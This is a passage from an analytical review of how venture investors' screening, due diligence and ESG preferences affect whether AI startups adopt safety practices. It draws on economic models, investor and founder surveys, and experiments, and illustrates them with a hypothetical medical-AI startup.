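A funder can also offer money on condition that the company changes. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024), an entrepreneur chooses between a clean technology and a dirty one that earns more but harms other people. Profit-seeking investors have unlimited money and will fund either. A fund that wants only a clean portfolio then has no effect, because it buys into companies that would have been clean anyway while the dirty ones raise money elsewhere. To have an effect, the fund must consider what each company would do without the fund's money, and accept a lower return to get a company to switch to the clean technology.

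Tern might have an offer of $17 million for 17% of the company from an investor who sets no safety conditions. A second fund could offer $17 million for 15%, provided that Tern pays for an outside test and fixes what the tester finds. If the company is worth $100 million, the two percentage points that the existing owners keep are worth $2 million, which the fund would in effect be paying for a safer product. The owners should accept the second offer if the test and repairs cost them less than that.

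This reasoning conflicts with the common practice of looking for startups that are already careful. Oehmke and Opp rank investments by the harm that each dollar avoids, so a careless company that would become safer in exchange for funding can rank above one that is already careful. They also cite work by Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier in which threatening to sell unless a company improves can work better than selling regardless, because the threat gives the company a reason to improve. A blanket exclusion of medical AI gives Tern no such reason, since it applies however careful Tern is.

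The model depends on two conditions that an AI investor may not meet. First, the limited partners who supply the fund's money must agree to lower returns, and most have not. Second, the investor must be able to see which technology the company chose and write it into a contract. This is possible for a test with 500 emergency messages, but much harder for a general-purpose AI model whose dangerous behaviour might appear only after release.

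Shareholders can also vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling shares or boycotting products. In a summary titled *Exit vs. Voice*, they explain that if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up, because cheaper shares attract buyers who don't care about pollution. Voting works much better in their model. An investor with tiny stakes in hundreds of companies loses almost nothing when one of them pays to stop polluting, so even an investor with slight concern for other people will vote yes. If most investors have that concern, voting produces the best result for society. If most are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither usually produces the best result.

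Votes of this kind are poorly suited to venture capital. According to the summary, engagement may be impossible when one person holds most of the votes or the company is private, and large shareholders are too reluctant to approve such spending because they bear too much of the cost. Tern's investor, with its 17%, would bear $170,000 of every $1 million spent on safety and could still lose the vote. A venture investor who wants a safety test therefore has a better chance of getting it before investing than afterwards.

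### Why startups can't replace an investor so easily

Anyone can sell a listed share to a stranger within seconds, but a founder has to find investors one at a time, often through people they both know, and persuade them in meetings. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 31% of deals came through professional networks, 20% through referrals from other investors, and only 10% from an approach by the company's management. Judging by how many term sheets the surveyed firms offer for each deal they close, even a startup that gets funded probably has only one or two offers.

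Landier and Lovo (2021), in *Socially Responsible Finance*, build this search into their model. A company that meets a responsible fund's standards can take money from anyone, but one that does not must find another investor. Its chance of getting funded is:

Φ = (1 − s)/(1 − ηs)

Here s is the share of the industry's capital that the responsible fund controls, and η (from 0 to 1) measures how easily companies and investors find each other. If η is 1, a rejected company always finds money elsewhere and the standards have no effect. If η is 0, each company gets one chance at funding, and its odds fall by the fund's share. With s at 30% and η at 0.5, Φ is 82%, and a founder would comply if compliance cost less than 18% of profit. With η at 0.9, Φ rises to 96%, and that limit falls to 4%.

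In this theory, screening has the most influence over founders with few contacts and the least over companies that investors compete to fund. This limits its usefulness for AI safety, since the latter build the most capable systems. Their large funding rounds may give screening somewhat more influence, because few investors could replace $10 billion that another withheld.

Landier and Lovo also find that a fund that restricts its portfolio companies' suppliers can influence companies it never finances. An investor in Tern could require it to buy its underlying model from a developer that publishes safety tests. The requirement would hardly matter to developers if it applied to one small customer, but it might if it applied to hundreds of startups.

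### Forty investors: an illustrative example

Suppose a founder pitches 40 investors, and each has an independent 5% chance of saying yes. The numbers are invented, but 5% is close to the share of startups in the survey that got a term sheet after meeting a firm. The chance that all 40 refuse is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%, so the founder has about an 87% chance of getting at least one offer. Now suppose some of the investors screen the project out on safety grounds.

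| Investors who screen the project out | Investors left | At least one offer | Two or more offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 87% | 60% |
| 10% | 36 | 84% | 54% |
| Half | 20 | 64% | 26% |

When a tenth of investors screen, a founder's chance of getting an offer falls by three percentage points, which a researcher would struggle to detect in funding data. When half of them screen, the project still gets an offer almost two times out of three, but its chance of getting two or more falls much further, from 60% to 26%. A founder with a single offer has little power to bargain, so screening could lower valuations and worsen terms well before it stops many projects from getting funded.

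The result also depends on how attractive the project is to investors. If each investor has a 20% chance of saying yes, the founder is almost certain to get an offer when nobody screens and still has a 99% chance when half do. If each investor has a 1% chance of saying yes, the founder's chance of an offer falls from 33% to 18%. The same screening can therefore barely affect a popular but careless project while nearly halving the chances of an unpopular one that is no more dangerous.

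Real investors do not decide independently. Many rounds have a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms before others join. In a blog summary of the survey by Gompers and colleagues, Buteau reports that venture firms share about 65% of their investments with other investors. One firm's opinion can therefore affect several other firms' decisions.

A small group of screeners can have a much larger effect if other investors copy them. Suppose only four of the 40 investors screen, but each tells four others why it declined, and those 16 drop out too. Twenty investors remain, and the chance of an offer falls to 64%, the same as if half had screened. If all 40 copied one investor, the founder would have a 5% chance of an offer, and no chance if that investor screened the project out.

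The effect also depends on which funders screen. Suppose only ten of the 40 are willing to lead a round, and the other 30 join only after someone else has. The chance that at least one lead makes an offer is then 40%. If five of the ten leads screen the project out, that chance drops to 23%. If all 30 followers screen it out instead, the chance stays at 40%, though the lead may have to supply all the money.

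Investors can copy approvals as well as refusals. A follower who would normally ask Tern about emergencies may assume that a respected lead has already done so. One careless lead can then cause several otherwise careful followers to skip their own screening. Which effect is larger depends on how investors react to each other's safety concerns, so theory alone cannot settle it.

### The signalling condition

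So far the founder has had no way to respond to the screen. But she could meet the requirement, and whether she does depends on its cost and on the funding she would gain. Her choice can act as a signal, an observable act that tells funders something they cannot see directly. A requirement separates careful projects from careless ones only if:

cost to a careful project < value of the funding gained < cost to a careless project

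Suppose two startups pitch the same 40 investors, and closing a round is worth $10 million to each startup's owners. Some of the investors will fund only startups that pass an outside safety test. One startup is careful, already keeps error logs, and could pass for $150,000. The other is careless and would have to spend $900,000 rebuilding part of its product to pass. These figures are again illustrative.

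| Investors who require the test | Gain in the chance of an offer | Value of that gain | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 0.7 percentage points | $68,000 | Neither |
| 4 of 40 | 2.9 percentage points | $293,000 | Only the careful startup |
| 20 of 40 | 23 percentage points | $2.3 million | Both |

With four screening investors, only the careful startup passes, so funders can tell which one is careful. With 20, both pass and funders can no longer tell them apart, but the careless startup has had to spend $900,000 on a better product. Patients are better off with 20 screening investors, although a funder who wants to pick careful teams would prefer four.

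Neither benefit follows if the careless startup can comply without becoming safer. A written policy, for example, might cost either company $5,000. Both would write one even if only one investor asked for it, and that investor would learn nothing about their products.

A safety requirement can also favour careless applicants if they can meet it more easily than careful ones. For example, a large, careless company with a legal department may find a 60-page questionnaire easier to answer than a careful company of eleven people does. A test of the product is less prone to this problem because a careful team has already done much of the work needed to pass.

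### The case for governing AI through due diligence

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about investors. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can steer AI development alongside regulation. Due diligence narrows the gap between what a company knows and what its investors know. Companies that expect close questions have a reason to keep good records and manage their risks, and investors can reward those that do with money. Tomei and colleagues express an investment's appeal as a risk-adjusted value:

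RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

X is the financial return, and E(X) is its expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by probability. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary. λ is the investor's aversion to risk, so a more cautious investor subtracts more for the same uncertainty.

The formula can explain why an investor would want a safety test. Suppose Tern's expected return is $20 million, the standard deviation is $30 million and λ is 0.3. The risk-adjusted value is then $11 million. A test that costs $500,000 and cuts the standard deviation to $25 million raises that value to $12 million. The investor therefore gains from the test even if they don't care about patients.

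The incentive disappears when investors stop worrying about risk, which Tomei and colleagues say happens during AI hype. With λ at 0.05, Tern is worth $18.5 million without the test and $18.25 million with it. Venture investors may even welcome a wide spread of outcomes, because a fund depends heavily on a few big successes. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 9% of exits returned more than ten times the investment and 24% lost money.

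Harm to outsiders is a more basic problem. Suppose Tern's agent will cause $3 million of expected harm to patients who never find out that it was at fault. None of that harm reduces X, so a $500,000 test that prevents all of it, but does nothing else for the company, lowers the risk-adjusted value from $11 million to $10.5 million. An investor who follows the formula should tell Tern to skip the test.

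Liability can reverse that advice. If patients could recover a third of the harm from Tern, its expected return without the test would fall by $1 million, and the test would pay for itself. The investor wants the test only if Tern must bear at least a sixth of the harm. The threat of losing customers can have the same effect. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harms like those to patients unless someone adds them, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

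Liability works less well for very large harms. A company worth $100 million cannot pay for $5 billion of damage, and an investor who put $17 million into it normally loses at most that $17 million. If insurers can estimate the risk, premiums for compulsory insurance could make investors take more of the harm into account.

Tomei and colleagues also argue that standardised disclosure would help investors judge AI companies. In their model, an investor's aversion to risk depends on how much information is hidden: λ = λ₀ × e^(s × I), where λ₀ is the aversion of a fully informed investor, I is the amount of hidden information and s is the investor's sensitivity to it. Investors who know less become more cautious if s is positive and more reckless if it is negative. They allow for both and do not estimate s, so their model cannot predict whether disclosure would bring AI companies more money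 or less.

Their case study of due diligence is BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and cut its market value by 55%. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose its liabilities and improve its safety and governance. But that pressure came after the spill, when BP was already bearing much of the harm as its own loss. The case supports the idea that investors respond to liability, but it is not evidence that due diligence before an investment prevents accidents.

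## What investors and founders say, and what startups' funding records show

Careful development helps an AI startup raise money only if investors notice and reward it. Most venture investors in one recent survey said that responsible AI pays, but fewer than half checked for it before investing. In an interview study, some founders described investors who cared little about how rigorously a startup had built its product. Other research compares AI startups' ethics practices with their funding records. Startups with a written ethics policy raised no more money than others, but those that had taken several costlier steps raised more. It is unclear whether these steps attracted investors or whether better-funded startups could more easily afford them.

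### What venture investors believe and what they check

Reframe Venture, one of the networks behind the 2025 due diligence tool, surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. It also interviewed 30 venture investors and LPs. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of survey respondents expected companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices to do better financially. Among those with more than five years of experience, the figure was 83%.

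The same investors thought much less of their own ability to judge those practices. Only 14% rated their firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha, and 27% thought they had enough expertise, compared with 74% for ESG in general. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence.

If all 56 investors answered both questions, about 41 expected responsible companies to do better, and at most 27 looked into responsibility before investing. At least 14 therefore thought responsibility affected returns but did not check for it. Lack of expertise may explain some of this. An investor who expects responsible companies to do better but cannot identify them has no reason to offer them a higher price.

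With so few respondents, chance alone could move the results a good deal. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on the 73% would be:

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 56) ≈ 0.12

The true share could then plausibly be between 61% and 85%. The margin of error on the 14% is about nine points, so the gap between belief and ability is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between experienced investors and the whole group could easily be due to chance, because the margin on the 83% is at least ten points.

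However, the sample was not random. Project Liberty Institute, a co-sponsor, says the partners distributed the survey to members of Reframe Venture, which has more than 500 venture investors, and ImpactVC, which has more than 700 members. Both networks attract people who already care about responsible investing. Reframe Venture also asked for more responses in its December 2025 newsletter, when 50 investors had replied and it hoped for 100, but the final total was 56.

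Self-selection of this kind could produce the 73% even if only half of all venture investors believed that responsible AI pays. This would happen if those who believed it were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to answer the survey. The share of all venture investors who check for responsible AI in due diligence is probably even lower than the survey found, since investors who never think about it had little reason to reply.

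The sponsors also had an interest in the answers. They had just released a due diligence tool, and Reframe runs training courses on responsible AI. Both main findings help them, because the belief that responsible AI pays creates demand for such services and the lack of expertise gives investors a reason to buy them. This interest doesn't make the figures false. But Reframe's research lead concluded in ImpactAlpha that the data support the view that responsible AI is good business, when the survey measured only how many investors hold that view, not their returns.

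### A larger survey of European fund managers

The European Investment Fund (EIF), a public body that invests in European funds, surveyed 538 fund managers in June 2026. About 62% ran venture funds, and the rest ran private equity funds that buy into medium-sized companies. More than 70% invested in AI.

EIF (2026) asked these managers how the importance of eight criteria for judging AI companies had changed over two years. The criteria were revenue, scalability and exit potential, proprietary data, customer retention, growth in usage, profitability, model performance and the quality of the management team. Revenue had become more important for 68% of managers, and model performance for 44%. Safety was not on the list, so the survey did not measure how much weight managers give it. Its absence suggests that EIF's researchers, who survey these managers every quarter, did not consider it one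 of the main criteria.

The managers also ranked their concerns about investing in AI. For nearly half, the top concern was that a few global winners will take most of the returns. Regulatory and policy uncertainty, the option closest to a worry about safety rules, came first for only 8%.

Money for AI companies was also plentiful. At the seed stage, 38% of managers thought there was too much of it and 28% thought there was too little. In such a market, a founder whom one investor turns down over safety is more likely to find another. In the economic models, this is when screening has the least effect.

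Henry Philipson, a marketing director at the investment firm Beringea, described a similar mood at SuperReturn Venture, a large fundraising conference held the same month. Philipson, who also helps lead a Reframe programme for startups, is sympathetic to responsible investing, but he wrote in an account published by UK Private Capital that the language of sustainability and ESG "took a back seat" to resilience, sovereignty and returns.

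### What limited partners say

Limited partners could give venture firms a reason to check. ImpactAlpha reported that about half of the venture investors in the Reframe survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. European funds said that pressure from limited partners was high but had not notably increased in recent years.

LPs worry about AI but are unsure what to ask for. VentureESG and Project Liberty Institute published a study of large LPs in February 2025. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% saw a significant long-term investment risk in failing to deal with the harms that data and AI technology impose on others, and 88% were interested in evidence-based due diligence questions about data and AI to put to venture funds. One European state investor said of AI that "we simply don't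 really understand yet what good looks like".

These percentages may come from very few institutions. No whole number of the study's 26 LPs gives 75%, since 19 would be 73% and 20 would be 77%. All the published figures would fit 16 respondents, with 12 worried about long-term risk, 14 interested in the questions and 3 confident of their own expertise. If so, a single LP changes each result by about six points. The participants were also in contact with organisations that promote responsible investing.

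Together, the two studies suggest a weak chain of supervision. Large LPs rely on venture firms' knowledge of AI, as ImpactAlpha reported, but few venture investors in the later survey thought their own firm was good at assessing AI risk. An LP that asks Tern's investor how it checks AI products may get a confident answer from someone who privately doubts the firm's ability to assess their risks.

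### What founders say about investors

Founders see how investors react to a careful product, but only from a founder's perspective. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups in the United States for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. The interviews covered funding, regulation, technical choices and the product's social effects.

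Many of these founders valued scientific rigour, but some found that it did not help them raise money. Two had presented the scientific merits of their technology to investors, who dismissed it as "science projects" or "high school projects". Others said that investors and customers wanted to see an accuracy figure above 90% and did not ask what it measured. One founder described switching from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy to reach that figure. Top 3 accuracy is how often the right answer is among the system's three best guesses, and allowing five guesses raises the figure without any change in the product.

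Careful work could even make a startup look worse. One founder included more varied training data so that the product would work for more kinds of people, but its accuracy then looked poor next to competitors' products, which used narrower and less realistic data. Tern could have the same problem if its agent and a rival's both handle 98% of clearly written messages correctly. If Tern also tests confusing messages and reports 91% overall, while the rival reports 98%, an investor comparing the two figures will prefer the rival.

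Investors' values mattered more directly to another founder, who looked for backers "not afraid to lose certain revenue" for shared principles and had refused some clients' requests. This founder's account shows a founder screening investors, but it doesn't show whether the company's ethics attracted investors or put them off. Other founders avoided venture capital because they expected it to push them towards publicity and fast growth. Some chose crowdfunding, which raises small sums from many people and leaves founders with more control.

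Not every founder can turn down investors. One told Winecoff and Watkins that being able to decline money was "a luxury". Another said that, with so much interest in AI, investors "find you". Startups that attract many investors can therefore choose ones who support careful work or ones who never ask about it.

Winecoff and Watkins did not interview any investors, so an investor who called a pitch a science project may have had sound commercial objections that the founder left out. They also recruited partly through their own contacts and did not intend the sample to represent AI startups in general. The interviews help explain how careful work can cost a startup money, but they cannot show how often this happens.

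### Who answered the startup surveys

James Bessen, Stephen Michael Impink and Robert Seamans, three economics and business researchers, tried to measure the link between ethics and funding across many startups. They contacted 3,790 AI startups worldwide between January and March 2021, and 225 (6%) responded. Most of the startups came from Crunchbase, a database of company funding, and the rest came from an incubator and two other researchers. The ethics questions were part of a yearly survey about the business of AI startups, so interest in ethics probably had less influence on who replied than it did in Reframe's survey.

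In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) matched the answers with funding records from the Crunchbase and PitchBook databases. Their regressions use about 150 to 160 startups. They asked whether each company had a set of ethical AI principles and whether it had ever given something up to follow them. Of 160 startups, 93 (58%) had principles. Because of them, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using certain training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. In an earlier summary, *Ethics and AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021) reported that 30% of startups with principles had dismissed an employee because of them, but 10 out of 93 is only 11%.

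They also asked about four actions that a startup might take with or without written principles:

- considering gender or racial diversity when choosing training data (46% had done so);
- hiring a woman or a member of an under-represented minority as a programmer (69%);
- offering training about unconscious bias (27%);
- seeking expert advice on ethical issues (35%).

These measures are part of responsible AI in the wide sense, but they mostly concern fairness and privacy, and none is a safety test. Tern could have taken all four actions without finding out how its agent responds to a patient with chest pain. The survey also did not ask whether any investor had required the principles, so it tests whether ethics practices and funding are correlated and provides little direct evidence about safety screening.

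### How the researchers corrected for differences

A response rate of 6% leaves plenty of room for the startups that answered to differ from those that did not. Bessen and colleagues used a method that the economist James Heckman developed for this problem. They first estimated how a startup's age and location affected its chance of responding, and found that Californian startups were much less likely to reply. They then calculated a correction term for each startup, called the inverse Mills ratio:

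λ = φ(wγ) / Φ(wγ)

Here w is the startup's age and location, and γ is how strongly each affects the chance of a response. φ is the height of the normal (bell-shaped) curve at the point set by w and γ, and Φ is the area under the curve up to that point. λ is larger for startups that were less likely to respond. Including λ in the main regression should remove the bias from who responded, but only if the first step captures what made startups respond. The method also works best when something affects whether a startup responds but not whether it has principles, and age and location could easily affect both.

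The researchers next used coarsened exact matching, which sorts companies into broad groups and compares those in the same group. They grouped startups by whether they were based in the United States, whether they were young, and whether they had fewer than 11 employees. Before matching, 75% of the startups without principles were young, compared with 56% of those with them. After matching and weighting, the share was 56% for both.

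Bessen and colleagues matched startups on three broad characteristics, which leave out a great deal, such as the founders' experience and the quality of the product. To learn how earlier funding relates to having principles, researchers would also normally match startups that had raised money with startups that had not. This study instead matched startups with principles to startups without them, so the funded and unfunded startups could still differ in other ways.

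### Earlier funding and ethical principles

Startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 were not clearly more or less likely to have principles. But those with an institutional investor at Series A or later were 25 percentage points less likely to have them. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Bessen and colleagues list earlier institutional funding among the things that made startups more likely to establish principles.

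The abstract seems to rely on another regression, which separates out startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 and had an institutional investor. These startups were about 30 percentage points more likely to have principles than startups that had raised money by then without an institutional investor, but about 17 points less likely than startups that had neither raised money by then nor had an institutional investor. Institutional funding therefore appears to help only in comparison with other startups that had raised money.

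Only about 18 of the 160 startups had an institutional investor at Series A or later, so different answers from three or four of them could change the estimate noticeably. The conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (July 2022), leaves the funding claim out of its abstract. This evidence is too weak to show whether institutional investors encourage or discourage ethical principles.

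Two other characteristics were more consistently associated with ethics: sharing data with a technology company, and having dealt with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, for example by deleting data or creating a compliance job. The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points, after the corrections for response, matching, size and location.

| Startups that had... | Had principles | Dropped training data | Turned down business |
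|---|---|---|---|
| raised money by the end of 2019 | No clear difference | No clear difference | 13 points more likely, but weak evidence |
| shared data with a technology company | 23 points more likely | 15 points more likely | 23 points more likely |
| dealt with the GDPR | 24 points more likely | 18 points more likely | No clear difference |

Corporate partners may therefore influence startups' ethics more than investors do. A technology company that shares data with a startup risks embarrassment or liability if the startup misuses it, so it may insist that the startup adopt ethical principles or choose one that already has them. Bessen and colleagues could not tell which happened. They describe the partners as high-technology firms and discuss Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the survey question asked only about "other technology firms", so a partner might be another small company.

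### Ethics and later funding

The evidence linking ethics to the money startups raise comes from a larger sample. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports 376 responses from 4,593 startups, a response rate of 8%. In this sample, 59% had ethical principles, almost the same share as in the smaller one. About 48% shared data with another company, but only 15% shared it with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

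Startups with a policy did not raise more money than startups without one. Those that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers tended to raise more, including follow-on funding from venture firms. Impink calls the policy a weak signal. This fits the signalling condition, because a careless startup can write a policy almost as easily as a careful one.

*Start-ups and AI ethics*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizes a related paper by the same researchers, who counted how many kinds of ethical action each startup had taken. Taking only one kind had little relationship with funding, but taking three or more had a significant one. The relationship seemed stronger for startups with more complex systems such as neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Startups that had an ethics policy and had discarded data because of it also tended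 to raise more money.

According to the summary, the researchers think a policy alone has no such relationship with funding because a startup can copy the wording from another company or ignore the policy after publishing it. About 40% of the startups with a policy had never given anything up to follow it. The researchers argue that actions are harder to fake, and that investors can see at least some of them, such as whom a company hires.

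Other actions are much less visible to investors. If Tern stopped using one clinic's messages because patients had not agreed to their use, an investor would learn of this only if Tern mentioned it or the investor asked, and could hardly reward it otherwise. Evidence that investors had heard about the discarded data before they invested would make the signalling explanation much more convincing.

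### Why the money may have come first

The first survey asked startups whether they had ever turned down business or dropped data because of their principles, but not when. These decisions may have impressed investors, or the startups may have been able to afford them only after receiving investment, as with a safety policy adopted after a funding round.

Raising money could make it easier for Tern to turn down a customer. Suppose a chain of clinics offers Tern $400,000 a year if its agent will advise patients on medication overnight, with no nurse on duty. Before the round, with six months of cash left, the founders may feel they have to accept. After it, with $17 million in the bank, they can refuse and look for another customer. If Tern refused and then answered a survey, it would count as a well-funded startup that had turned down business on principle, even though its investors had never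 asked about ethics.

A startup can also take some of these actions just by growing. Suppose each programmer a startup hires has a 25% chance of being a woman or a member of an under-represented minority. A startup that hires two programmers then has a 44% chance of hiring at least one such person, and a startup that hires ten has a 94% chance. Funding pays for hiring, so well-funded startups will report this action more often even if their attitude to ethics is no different. Controlling for size helps, but the 2022 paper only separated startups with fewer than 11 employees from larger ones.

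Successful startups also have more opportunities to act on their principles. A startup can't turn down business if it has no customers, and dropping data is harder if it has very little. Strong demand for a startup's product could therefore lead both to its turning down more business and to its raising more investment.

Competition for staff is another possible explanation. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, compared the responsible AI principles of over 8,700 firms with job advertisements, academic publications and patents. They argue that AI scientists strongly support responsible practices, so firms commit to principles to attract the best of them. These scientists' technical skill may also attract investors to the startups that hire them. Startups with ethical commitments would then tend to raise more money even if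 investors cared only about the scientists.

Knowing which actions came before each funding round would help, but the order alone would not show whether the actions attracted the funding. A promising product may both let a startup afford costly principles this year and attract investors next year. The startups from Crunchbase had also all received some funding already, so the results provide little evidence about startups that investors refused altogether, where a strict safety requirement might matter most.

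Investors may still reward ethical conduct, which would explain the difference between having a policy and taking costly action. But the same difference would appear if any startup can afford to write a policy and only well-funded ones can afford to act on it.

### What has changed since 2021

The first survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released and AI companies began to receive most of the world's venture capital. Its questions suit startups that trained their own systems on their own data. Many startups now build on another company's model, as Tern does. These startups may have little training data to drop, and their most important risks may come from that model. A similar survey today would need to ask whether a startup had delayed a launch after a failed test or paid more for a safer model.

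Research on responsible AI has been slow to reflect this change. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies published up to August 2025, found that most covered predictive or traditional machine learning and that generative AI remained substantially under-studied. The newer investor surveys by Reframe and EIF cover the current market, but they record what investors say and do not compare those answers with the companies the investors fund.

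## Experiments with real investors and founders

Unlike funding records, an experiment could show whether investors reward safety. Researchers would randomly choose which startups appear to have a safety practice, then measure how investors respond. No published randomised experiment appears to have done this with AI startups. *How to Disclose?* (2026) covers a related subject, but its four online experiments vary how crowdfunding projects disclose their use of AI, not how safe the AI is. The nearest evidence from investors and founders concerns ESG, especially environmental goals.

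### Invented profiles and real introductions

Zhang and Zou (2025), in *ESG Aversion*, studied the American venture market by building an online matching service. They asked 409 founders to rate invented investors and 129 venture investors to rate invented startups. Participants knew that the profiles were invented and that an algorithm would use their ratings to recommend real investors or startups to them, so careless ratings would get them worse introductions.

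Each founder rated 20 investors. Ten described themselves in terms of growth and financial success, four had a general ESG mission, and the other six were split evenly between environmental, social and governance missions. Each venture investor rated 16 startups, half of them with an ESG mission. Zhang and Zou assigned the missions at random, along with other features such as past performance and education. Profiles with and without a mission were therefore otherwise alike on average, so the experiments avoid the selection effect present in the startup surveys.

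Participants gave each profile several scores from 0 to 100. The table shows how much lower the average scores were than for profit-driven profiles.

| Score | Founders rating environmental investors | Investors rating ESG startups |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in making contact | 3.5 points below 60.4 | 3.1 points below 60.7 |
| Expected profitability | 3.2 points below 63.3 | 4.3 points below 52.7 |
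| Expected interest from the other side | 3.4 points below 59.5 | 3.8 points below 65.1 |

Founders were therefore 5.7% less interested in environmental investors. Zhang and Zou's introduction gives this figure for ESG-oriented investors in general, but investors with a general ESG mission scored only 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with profit-driven investors, social investors scored slightly higher and governance investors about the same. The descriptions of governance investors mostly concerned women in leadership and social impact, so the result doesn't show how founders would react to an investor who wanted a named person accountable for an AI system.

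Venture investors were 5.1% less interested in ESG startups, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%. The penalty was roughly 40% as large as the advantage of having founders from a top university.

Zhang and Zou repeated the founder experiment with 65 founders from Crunchbase. This time, interest in environmental investors fell by 13.7 points, and interest in social investors fell by 11.7 points instead of rising. The second group may be a better guide to AI founders, since 62% worked in information technology, compared with 22% of the first group. But the second group was small, and far fewer of its members ran businesses with ESG goals.

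### Beliefs about profit and taste

An investor might avoid an ESG startup because they expect it to earn less or because they dislike its goals. Zhang and Zou separate the two with a model of the gap between a person's rating of a profit-driven partner and of an ESG partner:

D = [τq / (τq + τη)] × [(αP − αE) + (βP − βE)] + cE

- **D** is how much higher the person rates the profit-driven partner.
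- **α** is how much the person expects a partner to add to profits, and **β** is how likely they think the partner is to work with them. P stands for profit-driven and E for ESG.
- **τq** is how firmly the person holds these beliefs beforehand, and **τη** is how informative the profile is.
- **cE** is distaste for ESG. It is negative if the person likes ESG.

The fraction is the weight people give to their prior beliefs. If τq is 3 and τη is 1, the weight is 0.75, and a prior belief that ESG partners are 8 points worse lowers the rating by 6 points. If a more detailed profile raises τη to 9, the weight drops to 0.25 and the same belief lowers the rating by only 2 points. Investors' preconceptions should therefore hurt a startup less if it supplies good evidence.

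The profitability scores measure the belief part of the model directly, and both groups expected ESG partners to be worse for profits. A separate survey of 281 founders suggests one reason. Those who thought an environmental investor would impose costly requirements also expected less financial benefit from that investor. Founders were also more negative if they thought such investors cared only about profit and were insincere about the environment.

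To measure taste, Zhang and Zou told founders that two of them would win $500. Each founder could keep the full prize or give up $20 to $80 of it for a list of 200 matched investors. Some founders were offered a standard list, some a list that favoured women, and some one that favoured ESG investors. Zhang and Zou told founders that the matching algorithm would favour these investors only when the matches were equally good, so founders had little reason to worry about profits.

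When profit was largely removed as a consideration, the preference reversed. About 44% of founders chose the standard list, and the share was 14 percentage points higher for the ESG list. The list that favoured women had no clear effect, which suggests founders were not just trying to look virtuous. Among venture investors, 24% paid for standard startup recommendations, and the share was 29 percentage points higher for recommendations that favoured ESG startups.

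The investor result comes from only 59 people. If the groups were equal in size, about 7 of 30 bought the standard list and 16 of 30 bought the ESG one. The founders' result is also less certain than it first looks, because a test suited to small samples gives an 8% probability of so large a gap arising by chance. Some buyers may also have had a practical motive, such as wanting contacts they could not easily find elsewhere. Still, investors and founders both seem to have avoided ESG partners mainly because they expected to lose money. An investor who expects safety to lose money could change their mind if safe products sold well.

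### German angels who would give up returns

German angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into startups, seemed to strongly prefer green companies. In *Investor Responses to Information Updates on Peer Behavior and Public Investment Policy*, Alt, Berger and Bersch (2023) gave 371 of them nine choices, each between three hypothetical startups. The startups differed in six ways, including expected return, time to profit and environmental contribution. Each startup either made no environmental contribution, claimed one without measurable evidence, or backed its claim with such evidence.

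Alt and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature affected the angels' choices, and divided the effect of a measurable contribution by the effect of one percentage point of return:

1.071 / 0.074 ≈ 14 percentage points

The average angel investor would give up about 14 percentage points of expected return, accepting about 21% instead of 35%, to back a startup with a measurable environmental contribution. Angels who had not been asked or told anything about green investing beforehand would give up 17 points. They would give up almost nothing for an environmental claim without measurable evidence.

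The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the American one. Alt and colleagues told the angels what return to expect from each startup, so the angels could not mark a green startup down for seeming less profitable. Their experiment is closer to Zhang and Zou's paid lists than to the profile ratings, and in both cases investors liked social or environmental goals once they had less reason to worry about profit. In a real deal, investors still have that worry because nobody gives them a reliable figure for the return.

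The German angels also had no money at stake in their choices. Green startups made up only 8% of their real portfolios on average, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness to give up 14 points of return, though good green startups may be scarce. Still, their stated preferences were related to their real investments. Among angels who said they would give up ten more points of return, the green share of portfolios was about two percentage points higher.

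Alt and colleagues also tested whether investors follow each other. Angel investors guessed that 27% of the startups in other German investors' portfolios were green, but the true figure was 12%. Angels who were told the true figure were willing to give up about four percentage points less return for a green startup than those who were told nothing. If investors treat AI safety the same way, publicising how few of them check for it could discourage the ones who do.

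### Specific claims and vague ones

The angels' indifference to unmeasured claims fits other research on startups' claims about themselves. Chan's *Moral signaling in startups* (2026) combines a survey, two survey experiments and an analysis of funding records. In the first experiment, strong ESG claims, such as a commitment to specific actions, improved how people saw startups, while weak claims made people trust them less. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Do startups really care?*, a summary of the work, vague claims reduced trust only in startups, not in established companies, which people already found more credible.

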